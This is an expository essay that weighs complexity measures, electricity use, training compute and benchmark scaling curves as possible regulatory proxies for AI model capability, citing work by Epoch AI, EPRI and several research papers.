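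Crutchfield and Shalizi make the main objection in *Thermodynamic Depth of Causal States*. One of their examples is a system with three states, A, B and C, that moves at each step to any of the three with equal probability. Identifying each past step takes log₂ 3, or about 1.58 bits, so the depth is about 16 bits after ten steps and 1,585 after a thousand. But Lloyd and Pagels had said that depth vanishes for purely random processes like this one. Crutchfield and Shalizi prove that the problem is general, because in the long run depth grows at exactly the rate at which the system produces randomness.

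They trace the contradiction to the choice of states. Lloyd and Pagels picked states that gave sensible answers in their examples but offered no rule for picking them. An observer who lumps everything into one state will find a depth of zero. If she splits a state into eight versions that behave identically, she adds three bits for every visit to it, and she can keep splitting to make the depth as large as she likes.

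Crutchfield and Shalizi also propose fixing the measure by counting two histories as the same state if they lead to the same predictions about the future. The three-state system then has only one state, because its past doesn't help predict what it will do next, and its depth stays at zero. They prove that no other set of states that predicts equally well makes depth grow more slowly. This seems to be an improvement, though depth then measures how much of a thing's past matters for its future instead of how the thing was made.

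The original measure fails the two-network test because the result depends heavily on how the observer defines the state and hardly at all on the quality of the data. Suppose training takes a million steps, each using one of a million batches of data chosen at random. If the state is the batch just used, each step adds about 20 bits, and both networks end with a depth of about 20 million. If the state is the full set of parameters, the final parameters may contain enough detail to identify almost the whole path, so both depths could be close to zero.

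The repaired version works better when the observer applies it to the networks' output. Random characters have a single state and no depth, while prose and code have a vast number of states. But nobody could calculate the depth for a real language model. With a vocabulary of 50,000 word fragments, there are about 10^47 possible sequences of ten fragments, and the observer would need to know how each affects what follows. A network that had learned the grammar of an elaborate but meaningless invented language would also score well. And an observer who analyses output is already studying the model's behaviour, which a capability test does more directly.

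### Logical depth

Charles Bennett, a physicist at IBM, preferred to measure an object's complexity by the computing time needed to produce it. In *Complexity in the Universe*, he first explains why energy is a poor guide. A vat of nitroglycerine has more free energy than a human body, and a bottle of sterile broth has more than the bacteria that would grow in it, yet the body and the bacteria seem more complex.

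His alternative is logical depth, roughly the time that the shortest programs take to print a description of the object. The exact definition is based on a computer running programs typed at random, some of which print the string that describes the object. The string is *t* steps deep with *b* bits of confidence if the programs that print it within *t* steps contribute less than 2^−b of the total probability of printing it. With *b* = 20, that share is less than about one in a million.

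A million zeros are shallow because a short program prints them quickly. A million coin tosses are also shallow, because the only way to print them is to list them, which is also quick. The second million digits of pi look just as random, but a short program can produce them by calculating pi and discarding the first million digits. That takes much longer, so the digits may be deep, although Bennett could not rule out a faster short program.

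Logical depth can differ sharply from thermodynamic depth. Bennett considers an old igneous rock thermodynamically deep because it gave off a great deal of heat over its history. But that history was uneventful, and if a short computer simulation could therefore reproduce the rock, it is logically shallow.

The standard objection to logical depth is that nobody can compute it in general. A string that looks random might be the output of a short program that runs for an extremely long time, and no method can always tell whether such a program will finish. The value also depends somewhat on the computer chosen as the standard. *Algorithmic statistics* (2016) notes that this dependence makes Bennett's simplest definition unsatisfactory, which is why he moved to others. For practical work, *Image Characterization and Classification by Physical Complexity* (2010) uses the time a computer takes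 to decompress a file as a rough substitute.

Bennett replies that the difficulty matters less when the cause is known. A process that a computer can simulate in *t* steps is very unlikely to turn something shallow into something much deeper than *t*. A neural network's cause is its training run, so a developer could put only an upper limit on its logical depth, set by training compute and any depth already in the data. Both networks in the test have the same training compute.

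The true values, if anyone could find them, might be even more misleading. The network trained on human writing is probably deep. Bennett argues that even a pull-tab from a beer can is deep, because it would hardly exist without a civilisation to make it, and the same goes for a library. The depth of the network trained on random characters depends on where those characters came from. If they came from coin tosses, the network's shortest description may be a list of its parameters, which would make it shallow. If they came from a pseudorandom generator, a short program whose output passes for random, then the generator and the training code together are a short description of the network. As far as anyone knows, following that description would take the whole training run, so the network could be very deep even though it produces only gibberish.

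### The assembly index

The assembly index is the smallest number of joining steps needed to build an object from its basic parts, when anything already built can be reused. Masierak (2026), in *Computational Complexity of Determining the Assembly Index*, gives the example of 01010. Joining 0 and 1 makes 01, adding 0 makes 010, and putting the earlier 01 in front makes 01010. This takes three steps, while adding one digit at a time would take four.

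The index belongs to assembly theory, which chemists and physicists developed to detect the products of evolution, including life on other planets. In chemistry, the steps are bonds. Sharma, Czégel and colleagues (2023), in *Assembly theory explains and quantifies selection and evolution*, give diethyl phthalate, a small organic molecule, an index of 8. They say that the index cannot detect selection by itself, because chance might produce one copy of almost anything. Their full measure therefore includes the number of copies:

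A = Σ e^(aᵢ) × (nᵢ − 1) / N,

where aᵢ is the index of each kind of object, nᵢ the number of copies of it and N the total number of objects. A complicated molecule contributes nothing if there is only one of it and a great deal if there are many.

Critics say the assembly index is data compression under a new name. Abrahão, Hernández-Orozco and colleagues (2024), in *Assembly Theory is an approximation to algorithmic complexity based on LZ compression*, argue that the index is equivalent to the methods behind ZIP files, which save space by storing a repeated passage once and referring back to it. They also point to research suggesting that crystals formed without any living thing can exceed the theory's threshold for life. A follow-up, *Assembly Theory Reduced to Shannon Entropy and Rendered Redundant* (2024), reports that one such method, LZW, performs as well as or better than the index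 on the same data.

Supporters of the theory answered with counterexamples. Kempes, Lachmann and colleagues (2025), in *Assembly theory and its relationship with computational complexity*, compare the strings zbzbzc and zzzbbc. Both contain the same letters in the same numbers, so any measure based on letter frequencies gives them the same value, but their assembly indices are 4 and 5. The assembly index also differs from LZW on long runs of one letter. Each joining step can double the length of a run, so 1,024 z's take ten steps, whereas LZW takes 45 by Kempes and colleagues' formula. They add that finding a string's exact index is NP-complete, so no known method is fast in every case, while LZW is fast by design.

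Masierak accepts a criticism that their proof used too restricted a version of the problem, and supplies a new proof. It shows that a string's assembly index equals the size of the smallest grammar that generates the string, which computer scientists already study as a form of compression. Each side is therefore partly right, since the index is not what a ZIP program computes, but for strings it is a known measure of ideal compression. Kempes and colleagues allow that this kind of equivalence may exist but say it wouldn't matter, because chemists can measure a molecule's index with a mass spectrometer. That may be a good defence in chemistry, but a file of parameters has no mass spectrum, so for AI the index is only a measure of compression.

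Compression of this kind can't separate the two networks. Compression programs could estimate the index of a file with billions of parameters, though nobody could find it exactly. The estimate would mostly reflect the file's length, since the parameters of either network contain few long passages that repeat exactly. Kempes and colleagues similarly concede that a chain molecule spelling out the first 100 digits of the number *e* would have an index much like that of a random chain. The index detects repetition, and the digits of *e* have a different kind of order.

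Including the number of copies makes A an even worse measure of capability. A dangerous model that exists only on one company's disk would contribute zero to A. If thieves copied it, its contribution would rise, and so might the risk, but the model would be no more capable.

### Landauer's bound

Another approach starts from the least energy that a computation can use. In 1961, the physicist Rolf Landauer argued that erasing information must produce heat. Before a computer erases a memory cell, the cell may hold 0 or 1, and afterwards it holds 0 in either case. Two possible states have become one, which lowers the cell's entropy. Since total entropy cannot fall, the surroundings must gain at least as much, in the form of heat. The minimum for each bit is

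kT ln 2,

where k is Boltzmann's constant, 1.38 × 10^−23 joules per kelvin, and T is the temperature. At 300 kelvin, a warm room, this comes to 2.87 × 10^−21 joules.

Current chips use far more energy than the minimum. By NVIDIA's figures, a GB200 rack draws 120 kilowatts and performs 360 × 10^15 eight-bit operations a second. Each operation therefore uses 3.3 × 10^−13 joules, over 100 million times the minimum for erasing one bit. An operation may erase many bits, but even if it erased 100, the rack would use more than a million times the minimum. On that assumption, a training run of 10^25 operations could in principle use less than one kilowatt-hour, while the rack at top speed would use about 930,000.

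Landauer's bound sets the minimum energy a computation could use, whether or not the computation is useful, because the minimum energy needed to erase a bit doesn't depend on what the bit meant. *Intelligence as Useful Structure* (Djordjevic, 2026) illustrates this with three simple learners, in a small version of the two-network test. In each of eight rounds, a learner receives two bits, one that determines the right action and one that is irrelevant.

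| Learner | What it stores | Minimum heat, in units of kT ln 2 | Correct actions in training | Score across new environments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rule learner | The useful bit | 16 | 100% | 1.00 |
| Lookup table | Both bits | 24 | 100% | 0.54 |
| Noise memoriser | The irrelevant bit | 16 | 50% | 0.00 |

The rule learner and the noise memoriser must release the same minimum heat, although the rule learner has learned everything it needs and the noise memoriser has learned nothing. The lookup table's minimum is 50% higher, yet it handles new environments worse than the rule learner. Djordjevic assumed the number of erasures for each design instead of measuring real hardware, so the example proves only that the amount of heat released need not reflect the amount learned.

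*Thermodynamic Limits of Physical Intelligence* (Takahashi and Hayashi, 2026) describes the opposite case, a device that copies information into blank memory by reversible steps, which can produce almost no heat. Blanking the memory takes energy, but if that happens outside the boundary within which energy is measured, the device appears to learn without using any. Chaisson had the same problem of where to draw the boundary when deciding which mass to count.

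### Intelligence per watt

Several researchers have tried to combine energy and intelligence in one formula. *Watts-Per-Intelligence* (Perrier, 2025) divides a system's power by its score on a set of tasks, with harder tasks counting for more. Perrier starts from Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter's theoretical definition of intelligence, which averages an agent's success over every computable environment. Nobody can compute that average, so he uses a finite list of tasks instead.

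Perrier then derives a minimum for the ratio from Landauer's bound:

watts per unit of intelligence ≥ kT ln 2 × F / (α × τ).

F is the hardware's overhead, τ is the length of time, and α is the most intelligence each irreversible operation can yield. The derivation assumes that intelligence can't exceed α times the number of irreversible operations. Perrier justifies this by arguing that planning erases information, because it involves considering several possible futures and discarding most of them. He acknowledges that the link is an assumption and that it isn't clear how widely it holds. Even if it does hold, α is hard to determine, because two networks can perform the same operations on the same chips, one usefully and one not, and only a test of what they can do would reveal the difference.

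The ratio also doesn't indicate capability. A system that scores 0.5 and draws 1,000 watts uses 2,000 watts per unit of intelligence, and so does a system that scores 0.05 and draws 100 watts. In Perrier's own example, a single network with the same parameters has a different ratio on each of three kinds of hardware. *Watts-per-Intelligence Part II* (2026) treats training hardware separately from the hardware used to run the finished system, which makes the accounting clearer but still requires a task score.

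Takahashi and Hayashi propose two separate measures instead of a single score. One is how much an agent learns per joule about the structure of its environment, and the other is how much its actions can influence, per joule, what it later observes. The learning measure could distinguish the two networks, since random characters have no structure to learn. But someone must first specify which structure counts, and Takahashi and Hayashi say that results are comparable only when that choice and the energy accounting are the same. They also warn that an agent can learn a lot of structure and still fail to achieve goals. Their measures are meant for comparing efficiency and suit that purpose much better than oversight. Measurements of what real models achieve per joule differ from these because they start from test scores.

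Djordjevic goes furthest in building usefulness into the definition. He counts only information that helps a system predict or control things that matter to its goals, and divides the gain in this information by the energy lost as heat while the system learns. A finished model that has stopped learning gains nothing, so its efficiency on this measure is zero, however capable it is. Djordjevic points this out and uses a separate capability test, which leaves out energy and measures the average success rate across a chosen range of environments.

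## Electricity use

A regulator could use electricity as a practical stand-in for capability without any theory of complexity. Utilities already meter it, and every operation in a training run uses some. But the number of operations per joule varies considerably.

### From operations to gigawatt-hours

A training run of 10^26 operations, the Californian threshold, would use roughly 100 gigawatt-hours (GWh) of electricity if each chip performed 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second and drew 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of the equipment around it. One chip would need 2.5 × 10^11 seconds, or about 69 million hours, to do this work, and at 1.4 kilowatts it would use 97 million kilowatt-hours. A hundred thousand chips would finish in 29 days while drawing 140 megawatts. The same energy would supply about 9,000 average American households for a year, based on the figure of about 29 kilowatt-hours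 a day in *What you need to know about AI energy use* (Ostrovsky, 2026).

These inputs fit the H100, NVIDIA's leading chip until late 2024. *Leading ML hardware becomes 40% more energy-efficient each year* (2024), by the research group Epoch AI, lists the chip's efficiency as up to 1.4 × 10^12 operations per joule, or 9.8 × 10^14 operations per second at its rated 700 watts. Training runs typically achieve only 30–40% of a chip's top speed, according to *Scaling Intelligence* (2025), a white paper from EPRI, an American research institute for the electricity industry. The figure of 4 × 10^14 is therefore at the upper end of that range. Networking, fans and other server parts roughly double the chip's own power draw, which gives the 1.4 kilowatts. The 100 GWh excludes cooling and power losses in the rest of the building, which add another 10–30%.

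In general,

energy = operations × overhead / (top operations per joule × utilisation),

where overhead is the total power divided by the power of the chips alone, and utilisation is the share of top speed that the chips achieve. The table applies this to 10^26 operations. The B200 is the chip that followed the H100, and EPRI calculates that it is 62% more efficient. Its overhead of 2.44 is an Epoch AI estimate for a whole data centre at peak load.

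| Chip and number format | Utilisation | Overhead | Energy for 10^26 operations |
|---|---|---|---|
| H100, 16-bit | 40% | 2.0 | 99 GWh |
| H100, 16-bit | 30% | 2.0 | 132 GWh |
| H100, 16-bit | 30% | 2.6 | 172 GWh |
| B200, 16-bit | 40% | 2.44 | 75 GWh |
| B200, 8-bit | 40% | 2.44 | 37 GWh |

The last row assumes that using less precise numbers doubles the chip's speed, as its specifications state. EPRI doubts that developers will get the full doubling in practice. NVIDIA's Vera Rubin rack widens the range further, because with the speed and power given earlier, the same run would take only about 10 GWh at 40% utilisation.

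Cooling affects electricity use less than the choice of chip does, but the difference can still be noticeable. Engineers describe it with power usage effectiveness (PUE), a site's total power divided by the power of its computing equipment. Epoch AI cites average PUEs for 2023 of 1.14 for specialised AI facilities and 1.43 for American data centres as a whole. Moving a training run from a typical AI facility to an average American data centre would thus increase its electricity use by about a quarter for the same computation.

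Epoch AI made a similar calculation for a real model, Grok 4, which xAI (now SpaceXAI) released in July 2025. Epoch multiplies 246 million H100-hours by 700 watts, by 2.03 for other hardware and by 1.2 for cooling and power losses, then by 0.75 because chips in training seldom draw their maximum power. This gives 310 GWh, or an average of 1.28 kilowatts per chip.

Grok 4's training took about 5 × 10^26 operations, according to Epoch AI, so its 310 GWh works out to 62 GWh per 10^26 operations. That is well below the figure in the table's first row, mostly because these estimates imply that each chip ran at 58% of its top 16-bit speed. xAI may have used 8-bit numbers for some of the training, or one of the estimates may be wrong, since they rest on vague public statements. A regulator who knew only the electricity use and applied the table's first row would have estimated about 3 × 10^26 operations.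 An error of that size would matter near a threshold, but the regulator could still tell a giant training run from a small one.

### Falling energy for the same capability

The record for a single data centre's IT power (the power available to its computing equipment) has doubled every 10 months since mid-2024, or grown 2.3-fold a year, according to Epoch AI's *AI energy use*. Epoch AI finds that the record for computing capacity has doubled every seven months, or grown 3.3-fold a year. Dividing the second annual rate by the first suggests that computing per watt at the record sites rose about 43% a year, close to the 40% that Epoch AI finds for leading chips.

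The 40% figure is uncertain. EPRI traces it to nine widely used AI chips, with a range of 30–60%. It also cites a slower rate of 26% from a larger set of 47 chips. The B200 came about two years after the H100, so its 62% gain amounts to 27% a year.

Because of these gains, power understates the growth in training compute. OpenAI trained GPT-4 on a cluster that drew 22 megawatts, and xAI's cluster for Grok 3 had a capacity of about 150 megawatts. Power rose about sevenfold between the two models, while training compute rose 20-fold. EPRI attributes the difference to longer training runs and more efficient hardware. If training compute grows fourfold in a year while runs become 26% longer and hardware becomes 40% more efficient, power grows by 4 / (1.26 × 1.4), or about 2.3-fold.

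Better training methods further weaken the connection between electricity use and capability. EPRI cites an estimate that they cut the compute needed for a given result to a third each year. Combined with the 1.4-fold yearly gain in hardware, this reduces the energy needed for a fixed capability about 4.2-fold a year. At that rate, a capability that takes 100 GWh today would take 1.3 GWh after three years, a 74-fold drop. With the slower hardware trend of 26% a year, the drop would be 54-fold.

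A fixed electricity threshold would therefore become outdated faster than a fixed compute threshold. After three years, a run just under 100 GWh could produce a model that would have taken 7,400 GWh at the start, about 24 times the energy that xAI used for Grok 4. The equivalent gap for a compute threshold would be only 27-fold, because better hardware doesn't change the number of operations. The change can be abrupt. DeepSeek-V3, from a Chinese developer, matched or beat Meta's Llama 3 405B on benchmarks with about a tenth of the training compute, and needed only about 3 megawatts of power.

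### One meter, many uses

A site's meter records only total electricity use. A site that draws 140 megawatts for 30 days uses about 100 gigawatt-hours. Its owner could have used that electricity for one training run of 10^26 operations, for a hundred runs of 10^24 on different models, or for no training at all and about 330 billion chatbot answers. The last figure assumes 0.3 watt-hours per answer, the upper end of the recent median measurements reported in *Global energy demands within the AI regulatory landscape* (Tanner, Belle and colleagues, 2026).

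A regulator can't assume a standard share for training, because the share varies too much between developers. EPRI cites a report that OpenAI expected to spend $3 billion on training compute in 2024 and $2 billion on compute for serving users. Facebook reported in a 2022 paper that 10% of its AI power capacity went to experiments, 20% to training and 70% to running finished models. Even the electricity used for development mostly goes to something other than the released model. According to Ostrovsky, the final training run accounted for less than a quarter of spending on research and development compute at OpenAI and two Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai.

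The same site can also serve several developers. Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* lists Anthropic, Cursor and SpaceXAI as users of the Colossus 2 data centre in Memphis. Epoch AI's *Colossus 1* reports that Anthropic agreed in May 2026 to use all of the computing capacity at the older site nearby. The customer there changed, but SpaceXAI still owns the chips and the same meter records the site's electricity use.

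A meter can also understate the electricity used by a training run, because one run can be spread over several meters. Google trained its Gemini models across data centres in separate metropolitan areas, and EPRI expects more developers to do this as single sites run short of power. Metering each group of servers and recording which job ran where would solve much of the problem. But a regulator with those records would know how many chips each job used and for how long, and could estimate the number of operations without using electricity data.

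### Capability per joule in real models

Perrier's ratio of power to intelligence was theoretical. *Intelligence per Watt* (Saad-Falcon, Narayan et al., 2025) measured something close to its inverse. The researchers wanted to know whether people could run more AI on their own computers instead of in data centres, so they focused on local models, which use at most 20 billion parameters at a time. They tested more than 20 of these models on eight kinds of chip, with about a million questions. Half the questions came from real ChatGPT conversations, most of the rest were reasoning problems, and the remainder were general and graduate-level exam questions.

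For questions with a known answer, a model succeeded if its answer matched. For conversations, another model judged whether the answer was at least as good as one from a much larger model, Qwen3-235B. Software sampled the chip's power every 50 milliseconds, with a possible error of 10–15%. Saad-Falcon and colleagues divided average accuracy by average power to get accuracy per watt. Dividing by the energy used per answer instead gives accuracy per joule, which also rewards speed.

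They compared the best local model and chip of each year. The last column here follows from the two before it.

| Year | Model and chip | Success rate | Accuracy per watt | Implied average power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | Mixtral-8x7B on NVIDIA Quadro RTX 6000 | 23.2% | 0.00079 | 293 W |
| 2024 | Llama-3.1-8B on NVIDIA RTX 6000 Ada | 48.7% | 0.00180 | 271 W |
| 2025 | GPT-OSS-120B on Apple M4 Max | 71.3% | 0.00418 | 171 W |

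Accuracy per watt rose 5.3-fold in two years. Saad-Falcon and colleagues attribute a factor of 3.1 to better models, which matches the rise in the success rate, and 1.7 to better hardware, which matches the fall in power. Accuracy per joule rose 18-fold. Models again contributed a factor of 3.1, but hardware contributed 5.9 because newer chips also generate answers faster.

These numbers are useful for designing a laptop, but as a measure of capability they have the same fault as Perrier's ratio, because a model with low accuracy can still score well if it uses little power. The score also depends on how the operator runs the model and on which chip. On data-centre chips, processing 64 questions together instead of one at a time raised accuracy per joule 11- to 20-fold. NVIDIA's B200 achieved 1.4 times the accuracy per watt of Apple's M4 Max when both ran the same models.

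A fairly capable model needs little power once trained, which is the more important finding for oversight. GPT-OSS-120B successfully answered 71% of the questions on a desktop computer whose chip drew less than 200 watts. Most of the questions were everyday requests or textbook-style problems, so the success rate is weak evidence about dangerous capabilities. But no electricity threshold could identify a misused copy of an open-weight model (one whose parameters anyone can download) running on such a machine.

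### What the law asks for

Few laws require AI developers to report energy use. The main exception is the EU AI Act, which requires providers of general-purpose models to keep technical documentation. Legal analysts take this to include the model's known or estimated energy consumption, according to Tanner and colleagues. The voluntary code that accompanies the Act asks for the energy used in training and a benchmarked amount of computation for inference. Under the EU's Energy Efficiency Directive, operators of large data centres report their total energy, water and renewable energy use.

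Elsewhere, most commitments are voluntary. The OECD added environmental sustainability to its AI principles in 2024. The G7's reporting framework includes a question about what companies do about environmental risks, and 18 of the first 20 responses mentioned energy or the environment. International standards define PUE and similar measures for whole data centres, but these measures don't separate AI from other computing. An IEEE working group, P7100, is developing a standard for measuring individual models and workloads.

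Tanner and colleagues describe almost all of these rules as ways to manage environmental effects and demand on the grid. The AI Act's extra duties for the most capable models depend instead on the number of operations used in training, and this division makes sense. An environmental rule should count the electricity that an inefficient cooling system wastes, because the power station emits carbon either way. For a safety rule, that waste only makes electricity use a less accurate measure of capability. A developer that halves its energy per operation does what an environmental regulator wants, but also makes its next model harder for a safety regulator to detect by electricity use.

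Safety regulators could still use the reports to check declared training compute. According to the table above, a run of 9 × 10^24 operations, just under the European threshold, should take between 3 and 15 GWh on H100 or B200 chips. If a developer declared that many operations but reported 100 GWh, regulators would have reason to ask for an explanation. The check works only if the energy figure comes from a meter, because a figure calculated from the operation count would not be independent evidence. Site-wide reports are less useful for this check. *From Chips to Grids*, by interface, criticises European monitoring for covering PUE and total electricity but not how intensively operators use their AI hardware.

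### The case for electricity

Electricity is most useful for finding out who has a lot of computing capacity, because large sites are hard to hide. xAI's first Memphis cluster drew 5% of the local utility's peak demand, which any utility would notice. Satellite images show land clearing, new roofs and the number of cooling units, from which Epoch AI estimates power. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* describes a Chinese site where analysts could tell that buildings were in operation because the cooling tower fans had the blurred colours of moving blades. According to Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026), its power estimates are within a factor of 1.4 of the true value about 80% of the time.

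Epoch AI's figures for several large sites show how well power indicates computing capacity. Epoch AI expresses capacity as the number of H100 chips that would provide the same amount of computing.

| Site | IT power | Computing capacity (H100 equivalents) | H100 equivalents per megawatt |
|---|---|---|---|
| New Carlisle, Indiana | 1,037 MW | 818,000 | 789 |
| Colossus 2, Tennessee | 946 MW | 1,112,000 | 1,175 |
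| Stargate Abilene, Texas | 824 MW | 1,019,000 | 1,237 |
| Fairwater Atlanta, Georgia | 636 MW | 769,000 | 1,209 |
| Colossus 1, Tennessee | 340 MW | 276,000 | 812 |
| Huawei Horinger, Inner Mongolia | 170 MW | 81,000 | 476 |

New Carlisle has the most power but only the third most computing capacity, because its Amazon chips compute less per watt than the newer NVIDIA chips at Colossus 2 and Abilene. The best site in the table gets 2.6 times as much computing from each megawatt as the worst. Power is therefore too imprecise a measure to rank close rivals, but it easily separates a company with a gigawatt from one with ten megawatts. The computing figures are also estimates, and Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* puts Colossus 2 at 1.5 million H100 equivalents instead of 1.1 million.

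Coverage is far from complete. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) gathered public data on more than 500 systems and estimated that they made up only 10–20% of existing capacity. By late 2026, Epoch AI was tracking 96 sites with a combined capacity of 19.6 gigawatts, including cooling. The AI chips sold by the end of 2025 would need about 30 gigawatts, according to Epoch AI, so at least a third of the world's AI power capacity is probably outside these sites. Grid records can also miss power that companies generate themselves. For example, xAI used gas turbines to bring a 140-megawatt data centre online in 122 days.

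Many training runs that matter to regulators are also small by these standards. Spread over 100 days, a run of 10^26 operations on H100s would draw about 41 megawatts, and a run of 10^25 would draw about 4 megawatts. Epoch AI generally tracks American sites only if they will reach about 100 megawatts, so either run could take place in a data centre too small for its list.

For small sites, an electricity meter is more useful for ruling out large training runs than for finding them. A building that draws one megawatt all year uses 8.8 GWh. With that energy, H100s could perform about 9 × 10^24 operations under the assumptions in the first row of the earlier table, just short of the European threshold. Vera Rubin racks could perform nearly ten times as many, just short of the Californian threshold. An inspector would therefore need to know which chips are in the building as well as how much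 power it draws.

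## Training compute and benchmark scores

Counting training operations avoids the differences between chips and cooling systems that make electricity figures hard to interpret. But developers often keep the count secret, and models trained with the same number of operations can differ widely in ability.

### Counting the operations

Outsiders have two main ways to estimate training compute, according to Epoch AI's *Estimation*, a guide to its database of AI models. One starts from the model's size and data. To process one token (a word or piece of a word), a network performs about one multiplication and one addition for each parameter. In training, it must also work backwards to find out how each parameter should change, which takes about twice as many operations again. That makes six operations per parameter per token:

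training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens.

Meta trained Llama 3.1 405B, which has 405 billion parameters, on 15.6 trillion tokens. Multiplying 6 by 4.05 × 10^11 and 1.56 × 10^13 gives 3.8 × 10^25 operations, nearly four times the European threshold.

Mixture-of-experts networks use only some of their parameters for each token, and the formula should count only those. DeepSeek-V2 uses 21 billion parameters per token and was trained on 8.1 trillion tokens, which gives 1.0 × 10^24 operations. Counting all 236 billion parameters would give 1.1 × 10^25 and wrongly put the model over the European threshold.

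The other method starts from the hardware:

training compute = chips × time × top speed × utilisation.

Meta used 6.4 million H100 chip-hours to train Llama 3 70B. At 990 × 10^12 operations a second per chip and 43% utilisation, the hardware method gives 9.8 × 10^24 operations, while the parameter method gives 6.3 × 10^24. Epoch AI records 7.9 × 10^24. The two methods agree better for Llama 2 70B, where the hardware method gives 7.7 × 10^23 and the parameter method gives 8.4 × 10^23. Epoch AI prefers the parameter method when it has the inputs, because the hardware method usually requires a guess about utilisation, which is typically 30–50% in large runs.

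Epoch AI is 90% sure that the true training compute lies within a factor of 3 of its "confident" estimates, 10 of its "likely" ones and 31 of its "speculative" ones. These errors matter most near a threshold. Epoch AI's estimate for GPT-4 is 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP, but its 90% range runs from 8.2 × 10^24 to 4.4 × 10^25, so GPT-4 could be on either side of the European threshold of 10^25 FLOP. For Mistral Large, Epoch AI worked from a report that training cost under 20 million euros. Assuming 1.90 euros per chip-hour and 30% utilisation, it arrived at 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP. At 26% utilisation, the estimate would fall below the threshold. A developer can calculate the figure much more accurately from its own records, so the uncertainty is mainly a problem for outsiders.

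Analysts sometimes estimate a model's compute from its benchmark scores when they know almost nothing about its size or hardware. Epoch AI warns against using these estimates to study how compute relates to benchmark scores. Such a study would be circular, like a test of Chaisson's measure that relies on the measure itself.

### From loss to ability

If developers keep the same training method and increase a language model's size and data together, its loss in predicting the next token falls along a smooth curve. A common form of this scaling law is

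loss = E + A / C^a,

where C is training compute, A and a are constants that researchers estimate from past runs, and E is the loss that no model can remove because text is never fully predictable. If a is 0.05, for example, ten times as much compute reduces the removable part by 11%, and a hundred times as much reduces it by 21%. Developers can fit the curve to small runs and forecast the loss of a large one before paying for it.

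A model with lower loss is usually more capable, because predicting the next line of a chemistry solution or a computer program takes some knowledge of chemistry or programming. But loss is an average over all kinds of text, so a model could reduce it by learning more football results without getting better at chemistry.

Steady improvement can also produce uneven test scores. Suppose a mathematics problem takes ten steps and a single mistake makes the answer wrong. A model that gets each step right 90% of the time solves 35% of such problems. At 95% per step it solves 60%, and at 99% it solves 90%. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (Zhang, Jin and colleagues, 2026) attributes the loose connection between loss and test scores partly to differences in training data, network design and how researchers run the tests.

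### Scores across models

Epoch AI compared training compute with scores on two benchmarks. GPQA Diamond consists of graduate-level science questions with four answer choices each, so random guessing scores 25% on average. MATH Level 5 contains the hardest problems in a collection of competition mathematics.

Below 10^24 operations, most models hardly beat guessing on GPQA Diamond, and some do worse because they misunderstand the format. Above that, scores rise by about 12 percentage points for each tenfold increase in compute. On MATH Level 5 they rise by about 17 points, with much more scatter. These are some of the GPQA Diamond results:

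| Model | Release | Training compute | GPQA Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 70B | July 2023 | 8.1 × 10^23 | 25% |
| DeepSeek-V2 | May 2024 | 1.0 × 10^24 | 42% |
| Gemma 2 27B | June 2024 | 2.1 × 10^24 | 35% |
| DBRX | March 2024 | 2.6 × 10^24 | 30% |
| Llama 3 70B | April 2024 | 7.9 × 10^24 | 38% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | July 2024 | 7.9 × 10^24 | 45% |
| Mistral Large | February 2024 | 1.1 × 10^25 | 34% |
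| GPT-4 | June 2023 | 2.1 × 10^25 | 33% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | July 2024 | 3.8 × 10^25 | 51% |

The models trained with the least and most compute have the lowest and highest scores, respectively, but compute is a poor guide to the ranking of the models in between. DeepSeek-V2 scored nine points higher than GPT-4 with about a twentieth of the compute, though it was released 11 months later. The two 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 models have the same estimated compute, but their scores differ by seven points. On Epoch AI's trend, a seven-point gain would take almost four times as much compute.

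The trend is also too shallow to distinguish models with similar scores. Doubling the compute adds only 3.6 points, and tripling it adds 5.7. Epoch AI would still call a compute estimate confident if it were wrong by a factor of three, and an error that large is enough to hide such differences.

Newer models tend to score above the trend. Alibaba's Qwen1.5 72B, from February 2024, scored 19% on MATH Level 5 with 1.3 × 10^24 operations. Seven months later, Qwen2.5 72B scored 58% with 7.8 × 10^24. On the trend, six times the compute should have added 13 points, but the score rose by 39. Most of the gain must therefore have come from something other than the added compute, such as better data or training methods.

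Epoch AI has no compute estimates for many of the best models, including OpenAI's o1, so its trends leave them out. It acknowledges that compute data are scarcest for closed and recent models. These are the models regulators most want to understand.

### The best score for a given amount of compute

An average trend mixes well-trained models with badly trained ones. Zhang and colleagues instead asked how well models can do with a given amount of pre-training compute if developers use post-training well. They used about 5,000 existing test results and tested another 2,400 open-weight models. Many of these were made by different people further training the same base model, which is a model that has only been pre-trained.

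For each benchmark, they estimated the score that 98% of models with a given amount of training compute don't exceed. They assumed that this score follows an S-shaped curve as compute increases, flat at first, then rising and leveling off. The fitting procedure adds a penalty for each model, equal to 0.98 times its distance from the curve if it is above and 0.02 times if it is below. The penalty for a model above the curve is therefore 49 times as large as for one equally far below, so the curve ends up near the top of the scores, with about 2% of models above it.

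Using the best score at each level of compute would let one odd model determine the curve. A version of Llama 3.2 1B with "Benchmaxx" in its name scored 83% on BIG-Bench Hard, a set of reasoning tasks, while the next-best version of the same base model scored 36%. Zhang and colleagues did not investigate the cause, but they list overfitting to the benchmark and leaked answers as possible reasons for such results.

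To check whether the curves hold over time, the paper divides the models on a public leaderboard into four consecutive periods, the last ending in March 2025. It then fits a curve to the models from one period and tests it on those from the next. The table gives the estimated attainable scores for models trained with 10^24 operations.

| Benchmark | What it tests | Attainable score at 10^24 | Did the curve hold for later models? |
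|---|---|---|---|
| IFEval | Following exact instructions | 82.8% | Mostly, with some early drift |
| BIG-Bench Hard | Mixed reasoning | 70.0% | Yes |
| MMLU-Pro | Broad knowledge | 56.3% | Yes |
| MATH Level 5 | Competition mathematics | 53.9% | No, later models did better |
| MuSR | Reasoning in several steps | 53.5% | Yes |
| GPQA | Graduate-level science | 42.4% | Yes |

"Yes" means that the share of later models at or below the curve was within two percentage points of the intended 98%. Knowing the compute helped modestly. Across all six benchmarks, the average penalty on later models was 21% lower for the S-shaped curve than for a flat line that ignored compute.

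Compute predicts the scores of individual base models less well. Zhang and colleagues found that base models trained with more compute often scored lower than those trained with less, while the best post-trained scores rose much more consistently. Their fitted curve is designed never to slope downwards, but they report the same pattern in the scores themselves.

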